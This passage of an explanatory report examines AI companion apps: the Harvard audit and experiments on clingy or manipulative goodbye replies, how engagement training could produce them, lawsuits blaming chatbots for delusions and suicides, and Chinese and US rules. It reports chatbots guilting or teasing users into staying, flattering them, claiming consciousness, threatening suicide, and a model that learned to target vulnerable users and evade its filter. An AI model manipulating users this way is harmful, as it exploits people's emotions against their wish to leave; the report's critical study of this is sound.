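The most common tactic, a remark such as "leaving already?", is also the mildest. Many hosts say this to their guests, and few guests feel manipulated. Even without that category, at least 246 replies in 1,000 would still count as manipulative.

The ranking of the apps is less reliable than the overall finding. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, while on Replika they set up new profiles. A user who has chosen to flirt with a possessive character may expect it to resist a goodbye, and an app with many such characters will score badly. Flourish's result shows that a companion app can let people leave politely, though finding no manipulation in 200 replies is still compatible with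 a true rate of about 1.5 percent. Results from one app also can't establish that its focus on wellbeing explains the polite replies.

### How much longer people stayed

In the first experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for fifteen minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers built on GPT‑4. Participants then had to send a goodbye, and Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics, worded as in the audit. They could then press a prominent button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The last column of the table comes from a later experiment, described below, in which other people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to give up the app.

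| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Coercive restraint | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

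All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply, by margins far too large to be chance. The paper's headline engagement increase of "up to 14x" refers to the messages people sent after the fear-of-missing-out reply. The multiple is so large because people who got a neutral goodbye wrote almost nothing. The best tactic added 82 seconds and about three and a half messages of roughly five words each. Some of that was unavoidable, because Jessie had said "before you go, I want to say one more thing", and people had to write back to find out what it was.

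A more serious weakness is that the researchers had told participants to say goodbye. They studied farewells because a user who says goodbye has expressed a wish to leave, but nobody knows how many of these participants wanted to. The researchers' reading of 250 conversations that continued after one of the tactics partly addresses this problem. In 75 percent of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving.

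A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the neutral reply with the fear-of-missing-out reply after five or fifteen minutes of conversation. The tactic worked again, and the length of the conversation made no difference. So the tactic doesn't need much of a relationship to work, although ten extra minutes are weak evidence of what happens after months.

### Curiosity, anger and good manners

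After the conversation, people rated how they had felt on reading Jessie's reply. Those who felt more curious after the fear-of-missing-out reply tended to stay longer. Angrier people tended to send more messages but not to spend more time, which fits short, irritated answers. Guilt and enjoyment didn't explain either the time spent or the number of messages. In the second experiment, the fear-of-missing-out reply raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100, while average enjoyment stayed between 56 and 58 in every group.

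However, the enjoyment questions were about whether continuing had seemed likely to be fun, not whether the extra minutes were fun. The result therefore shows that the tactic made people curious without making the conversation look more appealing, but not that they got nothing out of staying.

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the longer chats to curiosity and anger, but the conversations they read suggest that politeness also kept people talking. About 43 percent of the participants who stayed answered politely, compared with 31 percent who were curious and 15 percent who reacted negatively. Politeness was common even after the harshest replies. One participant, whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm, offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". The questionnaire didn't measure politeness, so how much of the extra time it explains is unknown. It could easily matter more outside the laboratory,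 since people are presumably more reluctant to be rude to a companion they have known for a year.

### What the tactics cost a company

None of the experiments measured trust directly, but the third came closest. In it, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app called Companiona and rated how manipulative the reply was, whether they would stop using the app and whether they would warn others about it. Replies that used restraint or emotional neglect did badly on all three measures and made people more likely to say the company deserved to be sued. Pressure to respond raised the intention to stop using the app by less, and premature exit and fear of missing out made no significant difference.

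These are reactions to a single message in an app that nobody was using, so they are weak evidence of how many real customers would leave. If they are roughly right, the tactic that held people longest is also the one that harms a company least. De Freitas tells Karpas that people are "not very good at detecting" this tactic. That is a slight overstatement, because participants rated all five tactics as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they didn't seem to hold this one against the app.

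Noticing the tactic may offer some protection. According to the abstract of a talk De Freitas was due to give in August 2026, HBS AI Institute's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), people who perceive an intention to manipulate are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity. A company that cared only about time spent in the app would then do best with hooks its users don't recognise, and would learn little about the problem from complaints.

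### Manipulation by whom?

"I need you, don't go" is manipulative when it comes from software that won't be lonely, because it appeals to the user's conscience with a false claim instead of giving a reason to stay. A teaser is manipulative if there was nothing worth staying for. "Leaving already?" is barely manipulative. A user who asked for a jealous lover is in a different position from one who wanted someone to chat with, but the audit can't distinguish between them.

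A developer may have instructed the chatbot to keep users from leaving, but the behavior could also arise without anyone at the company intending it. Training on engagement may have taught the chatbot to do this. For example, Chai's reward for longer conversations counted the last reply of every conversation as a failure. Or the model may be imitating people, because fiction is full of characters who beg each other to stay.

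Training could certainly produce such replies without anyone writing them. Suppose a model answers 5 percent of goodbyes with a fear-of-missing-out hook and the rest neutrally, and a developer rewards it with one point for every further message. Using the averages from the experiment and the formula from the first section with $\beta = 1$, the odds of a hook after training are

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times e^{\,3.60-0.23} \approx 1.5$$

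or about 60 percent of replies.

The audit's results don't look much like the product of such training. A model trained hard on engagement should favour the tactics that work best, but the two most common in the audit, premature exit and emotional neglect, gained the fewest messages in the experiment. The most effective tactic was only the fourth most common. Chai, the only one of the five companies known from earlier sections to have rewarded conversation length, also had the lowest rate of these tactics. This evidence isn't decisive. Guilt may work better on people in love with their companion than on strangers paid to chat, and Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025) reports that De Freitas had previously found that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with theirs. Chai's published experiment is also old, and the other companies may train on engagement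 too. Still, imitation seems the more likely source of most of the clingy replies.

De Freitas and colleagues leave the question open, including whether the designers know how often their chatbots do this. In IBTimes UK's *AI Breakups Are Leaving People Totally Shattered*, Raffaele Ciriello, a researcher at the University of Sydney, makes the related point that companions that seem to reject their users follow learned patterns and don't consciously choose to. Someone with access to the models could find out more by sending the same goodbyes to the same character with and without the developer's instructions, and before and after any training on engagement. The answer would determine the remedy, which might be to delete a line from the prompt, change the reward or add examples of graceful goodbyes. It matters less for responsibility, because a company can't call the replies accidental if it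 has read the audit and left them unchanged.

In MindSite News' *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (2026), Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, who now advises the company, answers critics of companion apps in general by comparing the apps' arrival to that of the smartphone. She sees it as something that is probably bad for people in many ways and also good for them. That may be right about companion apps as a whole, but it is a poor defence of these replies, because an app can comfort people and still let them leave when they say goodbye. De Freitas thinks chatbots could in principle keep the benefits without the harms.

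### Hooks before and after the goodbye

An audit of single replies misses much of what keeps people talking. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users describe companions that ended every turn with another question. One man told his companion that her words had made him feel better, which could have been a natural place to stop, and she asked him to describe the feeling. Another left for school and got a friendly goodbye and a request to report back that night. That reply would probably have passed the audit, though it gives him a reason to return. Questions like these are hard to judge, because a chatbot that never asked any would seem cold, and Meta's heart-trained models arguably got worse when they asked fewer.

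Companion apps can produce much stronger pleas when a user breaks up with them than when the user logs off. IBTimes UK describes what appears to be the same study, which covered 16 young adults in romantic relationships with companions, and reports that one companion generated a suicide threat when its user suggested breaking up. It also reports a Carnegie Mellon-led analysis of 2,782 Reddit posts and 16 interviews with people who struggled to disengage. Both studies are preprints and focused on people with intense relationships or difficulty leaving, so they can't show how common such responses are.

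Newer automated tests are designed to cover more of the conversation. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses a language model to identify "engagement hooks", including cliffhangers, guilt about the user's absence, and affectionate sign-offs after a factual question. It also counts "I'm always here for you" as a hook, which many people would call ordinary kindness, so a high score needs careful interpretation. *CompanionSafe* (2026) uses simulated users with detailed backgrounds and problems. In one of its conversations, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite passed because it let the user leave promptly and without pressure. Both tests grade what the chatbot writes, and neither shows whether a real person would have stayed.

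No one seems to have published a similar audit or experiment for voice companions, including xAI's, which are animated characters that people can talk to aloud. The text results may not carry over. Hanging up while someone is speaking feels ruder than ignoring a line on a screen, so politeness could have a stronger effect, although a caller can also hang up before the reply begins. A hurt tone can also apply pressure that a transcript doesn't show, by turning a polite "Okay, good night then" into a reproach. Researchers could test this by playing people those words in a neutral voice and a hurt one, and timing how long they take to end the call.

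## Lawsuits and laws on emotionally engaging AI

Families and state governments in the United States have filed many lawsuits against AI companies over delusions, dependence and deaths that they blame on chatbots. Their accounts of events are allegations. Most of the suits concern a chatbot's words rather than its voice, but a court in California may have to decide what a voice adds to a chatbot's influence before researchers have properly tested it. Several states have passed laws on companion apps, and China has introduced national rules that treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right.

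### The suit over Gemini Live

On 4 March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* describes the case as a wrongful death and product liability suit in the federal court for Northern California. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* says it appears to be the first wrongful death suit over Google's chatbot, Gemini.

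Jonathan Gavalas started using Gemini in August 2025 for help with writing and shopping. His family claims the chatbot's tone changed after he began using Gemini Live, the voice mode. The Guardian's *Google faces lawsuit after Gemini chatbot allegedly instructed man to kill himself* describes the voice chats as able to detect people's emotions and respond in a more human-like way. According to court documents, he told the chatbot on the first night that it was "way too real".

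A complaint alleges that Google's Gemini convinced a man that it was conscious, that they were in love and that he had to free it from captivity, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*. The complaint also alleges that Gemini guided him on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport (O'Brien, 2026). He died by suicide on 2 October 2025.

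The family blames Gemini's design and accuses Google of knowingly exploiting emotional vulnerability to maximise engagement, according to International Business Times UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life*. The complaint cites "emotional mirroring, sycophancy, and narrative immersion", according to Gadget Review's *Father Sues Google, Claiming Gemini Replaced Reality for Son*. Narrative immersion seems to mean stories that Gemini can keep going for weeks and that make it seem sentient, as Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit* explains. The family also alleges that conversations about violence and suicide triggered no human review.

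Google replies that it designed Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm, according to Law Commentary's *Google Sued Over Gemini AI Chatbot’s Alleged Role in Man’s Suicide*. This answers the charge of bad intentions better than the charge of faulty design, because a model can behave in ways its developer never wanted, as OpenAI's April 2025 update did.

The claim about voice will be hard to prove. Any change after the switch to Gemini Live may not have come from the voice, since Gavalas may also have started talking about different things. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, assigning people to voice did not significantly change their dependence, though the trial could easily have missed a severe effect on one person in several hundred. An expert witness could send the messages in his logs to the same version of Gemini many times, half typed and half spoken, and compare how often it claimed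 to be conscious or in love. Even if the replies were alike, the voice could still have made them more convincing, which only an experiment with people could test.

### Raine, Garcia and other private suits

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later died by suicide, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025. They accuse the company of designing a defective product that gave a minor dangerous information, putting profit ahead of children's safety, and failing to warn parents.

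Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and blames his "misuse" of it. OpenAI's terms of service prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. The company also argues that the complaint quotes the chat logs selectively, and that Adam told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began at age 11 and that people around him had ignored his requests for help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, calls the response disturbing and says Adam used ChatGPT in the way its makers had programmed it to act.

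The terms of service are the weaker part of OpenAI's defence. Few teenagers in distress will have read them, and a company that forbids certain conversations can also build its product to end them. The teenager's history matters more because it bears on whether he would have died anyway, but it doesn't settle who is responsible. In the experiment with simulated users, the model learned to harm specifically those who were easiest to influence, so a developer can foresee that vulnerable people will be the ones hurt.

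Garcia v. Character Technologies concerns a 14-year-old who allegedly killed himself after becoming obsessed with a Character.AI chatbot based on Daenerys Targaryen, a character from *Game of Thrones*. Because Character.AI sells relationships with characters, the case raises the question of what limits such a product needs for children. The case against OpenAI involves ChatGPT, a general assistant, and raises the question of whether the company should have noticed that a tool used for homework was being used for something else.

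Other plaintiffs blame more specific chatbot behaviors. The family of Tiru Chabba, who died in a shooting at Florida State University in 2025, sued OpenAI in May 2026. They allege that ChatGPT accepted the accused man's delusions, elaborated on them and asked "tangential follow-up questions" to keep him engaged. According to Gold (2026), in *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim’s family alleges in new lawsuit*, OpenAI answers that ChatGPT gave widely available factual information and encouraged nothing harmful. Follow-up questions can't be a defect in themselves, since good listeners ask them too. The family's argument would be stronger if OpenAI had rewarded questions because they prolonged conversations, but only the company's records could show whether it did.

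OpenAI has lost one ruling on a procedural point. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. His estate sued in federal court and hers in a California state court. OpenAI argued that the federal case should not proceed alongside the state one. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg rejected this argument in April 2026. He reasoned that whether "GPT-o4" (presumably GPT‑4o) encouraged delusions in a way that caused her death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused his. He did not decide either question.

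### The states' case against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. They coordinated the suits, which share long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that nine state courts will consider many of the same claims, because Florida had already sued in June. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group, announced further private suits the same week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. California has combined many of the earlier private cases into one coordinated proceeding.

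The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, for presenting ChatGPT as safe and trustworthy, particularly to parents, when it was harmful. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. They cite sycophancy as evidence, arguing that the models' flattery and imitated emotion show that OpenAI was working to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependence.

OpenAI's published statements don't support so strong a claim about its motives. The company says the flattery of April 2025 was an unintended result of how it weighted its rewards. But the states may not need to prove motive. Showing that OpenAI had no good basis for calling ChatGPT safe would support the charge of deception, even if nobody at the company wanted dependent users. The states also wouldn't have to reconstruct the state of mind of each person who came to harm, which is the hardest part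 of the families' cases.

The lawsuits could also produce evidence that researchers lack. OpenAI has never published the weight it gave to thumbs-up ratings or the full results of its A/B tests. If a court orders it to hand over such records, outsiders might learn whether its staff knew that a change would increase dependence.

### What China's rules require

China's Interim Measures for AI services that imitate people took effect on 15 July 2026. According to a full translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), they apply to services for the Chinese public that both simulate a person's personality, way of thinking and communication style and provide sustained emotional interaction. The measures cover speech, text, images and video. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research tools are exempt if they don't involve sustained emotional interaction.

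The government doesn't oppose AI companionship itself. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, says the rules aim to curb emotional dependency, but they also encourage companies to expand services for children and older people in an orderly way.

Article 8 bans psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. It also bans excessive catering to users that induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. In City-Yuwa's translation and the summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a service seems to violate this second ban only if it both induces dependence and damages relationships. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* puts an "or" between the two, so either would be enough. Under the first reading, a chatbot that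 made a widow dependent without damaging her friendships would not violate the ban.

Article 10 might still cover her. It forbids providers to make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. But a company that rewards long conversations, as Chai did, could say that its goal is entertainment and that any dependence is a side effect. Whether the rules apply to such a company depends on whether regulators infer its goal from what it optimises or from what it says it wants.

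Other, more concrete provisions require providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI and to display a prominent warning when someone shows signs of excessive dependence. Providers must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. The full text applies this reminder to everyone, though the table in Latham & Watkins' summary could be read as limiting it to users who seem dependent.

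The two-hour rule is aimed at extreme sessions and will do little about shorter nightly conversations. Even the heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged far less than two hours a day, and the sleepless man in the first section would probably not have heard a reminder either.

The rule on leaving is better designed. When a user asks to stop, by closing a window, giving a voice command or typing a keyword, the provider must end the service promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. This appears to prohibit the hooks in the Harvard audit of companion apps, including the teaser that kept people longest. Deciding what counts as asking is difficult. "Log out" clearly does, but people also say "right, I should sleep" and carry on talking. A voice system that hung up at every such remark would frustrate users, but if it waited for an exact command, it could keep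 urging them to stay.

### Distress and false alarms

Providers must also watch for distress. If a user shows extreme emotion, the service must give calming replies and encourage them to seek help. If there are clear signs of a threat to someone's life, such as suicidal intent, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact, whose details it must ask for at registration.

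A system that listens to tone might notice danger that a transcript doesn't show, so this duty gives companies a reason to adopt the kind of measurement that Hume AI sold. It also makes errors more serious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a service's 100,000 users are in crisis, and that a detector flags 90 percent of them but also 2 percent of everyone else. The share of flagged users who are really in crisis is

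$$\frac{90}{90 + 1{,}998} \approx 4\%$$

There would be about 22 false alarms for every real one. That may be acceptable if an alarm only prompts a gentle question, but not if it leads to calling a user's parent. Human review would remove many of the mistakes, but strangers would read private conversations. OpenAI already does something similar. According to Just Security, its systems and trained reviewers may notify a teenager's linked parents in cases of acute distress and, in rare cases, the police.

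Providers may not offer children virtual partners or relatives, and they need a parent's consent to offer other human-like services to anyone under 14.

### How companies responded

In early July, ByteDance and Alibaba told users they would shut down the custom characters in their chatbots (Chen, 2026, *Are we human?*). ByteDance's Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Alibaba's Qwen about 166 million. Qwen began removing its characters on 10 July and Doubao planned to follow on 15 July, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. Tencent's Yuanbao had removed its characters in June.

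Popular characters included virtual boyfriends and girlfriends, unlicensed therapists and copies of pop idols, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*. Some people had modelled characters on dead relatives and were mourning them again. Others were angry at losing someone they regarded as a lover, and some parents of small children were relieved. Doubao's users had about ten days' notice, less than the fifteen OpenAI gave before removing GPT‑4o. The rules require advance notice when a service closes but don't specify how much.

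The rules don't prohibit virtual partners for adults. The companies removed more than they had to, probably because deleting a feature is safer than guessing how regulators will define sustained emotional interaction. The fines can't have worried them much, since the maximum is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which for Doubao is less than a hundredth of a cent per monthly user. The much more serious threats to a company of that size are that regulators can also suspend a service and that app stores must check that an app has completed its safety assessment before they list it.

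It is doubtful whether the shutdowns reduced dependence. ByteDance directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, and smaller apps kept running. Chinese media reported that Maoxiang has its own anti-addiction system, but its privacy policy says only that it "may" require proof of age. Minors can also register with an adult's details. People who used Doubao for homework and happened to chat with a character may well have stopped chatting with characters, but those most attached to their companions had the strongest reason to move to Maoxiang.

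### American laws on companion apps

California's SB 243, in force since the start of 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the user is talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to maintain protocols against producing content about suicide or self-harm. Operators must also protect users they know are minors from sexually explicit material and remind them every three hours to take a break. New York's law, S3008C, defines companions similarly and has much the same focus.

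| | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | All users | If a reasonable person might be misled | Reminders that it is a computer |
| Crisis response | Calm the user, intervene, call a contact | Protocols against suicide and self-harm content | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer to crisis services |
| Dependence among adults | Inducing it may not be a service goal | No comparable rule | No comparable rule |
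| Enforcement | Assessment before launch, suspension, fines | Lawsuits and penalties afterwards | Lawsuits and penalties afterwards |

Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 take effect on 1 January 2027. They address suicide, self-harm, sexual exploitation and certain manipulative tactics, including messages in which the chatbot acts abandoned. Such messages resemble the "emotional neglect" tactic in the Harvard audit. The protection against these tactics covers only minors.

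In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions. Nearly a year later, the inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action, according to Just Security.

These laws are hard to apply to a general voice assistant such as GPT‑Live. Lawmakers had companion products in mind, but people can turn a writing assistant into a confidant without the developer changing anything. In China, a customer-service line that answers a frustrated caller in an apologetic tone would probably be exempt, because the call is about a bill and ends when the problem is solved, but the same voice model in a bedtime companion would be covered. Whether an assistant that does both jobs is covered depends on how each person uses it, which its maker can find out only by monitoring their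 conversations.

Even if the American laws apply to such an assistant, the duties they impose would hardly have helped the sleepless man, because he knows he is talking to a machine, he isn't a child and he isn't suicidal. Disclosure also did little to reduce a chatbot's influence in the labeling experiments described earlier.

### Can a law reach the reward?

The main provisions of these laws govern what a service does once people are using it, and none of them restricts what a reward model may predict. A developer could train a chatbot on conversation length and still comply with the disclosure and crisis rules in California and New York if the chatbot identifies itself as an AI and handles emergencies properly.

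China comes closest to regulating training. Besides banning dependence as a goal, it requires providers to get separate consent before they train models on users' sensitive personal information. For a voice system, this might include a recording of someone crying about a diagnosis. It would presumably not include the most common signals of satisfaction, such as a thumbs-up or the number of further messages a user sends, so developers could still train on those without separate consent.

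The safety assessments cover training data, crisis handling and how long people use the service, but as Just Security points out, they have no separate category for emotional dependence. A regulator could also ask which signals a company rewards, how much weight each one carries, and what happens when that weight changes. Meta's experiment with three weights on hearts shows that a company can produce this information.

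Banning training on engagement data would be easier to write into law but also easy to get around, because a company could pay annotators to pick the most engaging replies, as Meta did. A useful rule would have to cover the training's effects on users as well as the source of the labels.

### Speech, choice and vague terms

The same article of China's rules that deals with dependence also bans content that violates "socialist core values", promotes "historical nihilism" or spreads rumours. A government can therefore use a law on how chatbots treat users to control political speech, and critics of AI regulation have reason to cite this one. But another country could adopt the rule on leaving without the political clauses.

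A narrower objection is that "I'll miss you" is also speech, and people are entitled to stories with clingy characters. Rules about design largely avoid this problem, because requiring a service to stop when asked doesn't forbid any particular sentence. A ban on excessive catering still raises it, because officials would have to read what a chatbot said to judge whether it had catered to someone excessively.

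The disagreement about adult choice is more fundamental. Xin Yanyan of Fudan University (2026), who compared a draft of China's rules with the laws of New York and California, argues that the American approach treats AI as a neutral tool. Adults decide what kind of artificial intimacy they want and bear the consequences, and the law intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach, in Xin's view, assumes that users are vulnerable and builds social values into the design.

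The American view has some merit. An adult who had talked to the same character every evening for two years lost it because of a rule meant to protect people like them, though nobody had shown that the character was harming them. In a survey that Just Security cites, nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and 91.7 percent of those found the advice helpful. That figure measures approval, which earlier sections gave reasons to distinguish from benefit, but it still has some value as evidence.

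The objection based on respect for choice is strongest against measures that remove a companion altogether. A law that makes a chatbot accept a user's goodbye, by contrast, upholds the user's choice to leave. The objection also has little force against making companies disclose what they optimise, because people can't consent to a kind of tuning that nobody has told them about.

Lawyers' most common complaint about these laws is that they are vague. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), writing in Sun Yat-sen University's journal, criticise China's rules for defining concepts loosely, leaving it unclear which companies are responsible, and dividing vulnerable users too crudely. Just Security concedes that what harmlessly comforts one person can make another dependent, but argues that the problem is real even if it is hard to say where harm begins.

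More precise rules, such as the lists of forbidden tactics in Oregon and Washington, make clear what companies must avoid. But a model trained on engagement can learn tactics that aren't listed, much as the booking assistant trained on simulated users learned to get past its filter. A broad ban on inducing dependence would also cover new tactics but leave honest companies unsure what they may do.

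Dong and Wang would define the central concept with a general description and a list of examples, and separate the duties of direct and indirect providers. Separating those duties would have mattered for a product like Hume AI's EVI, because responsibility for it was often divided among three companies. They also want vulnerability under the law to depend on users' mental condition as well as their age. This would direct protection to the people who seem to need it most, but providers would first have to identify them, and a model that can do that has the information needed to target them.
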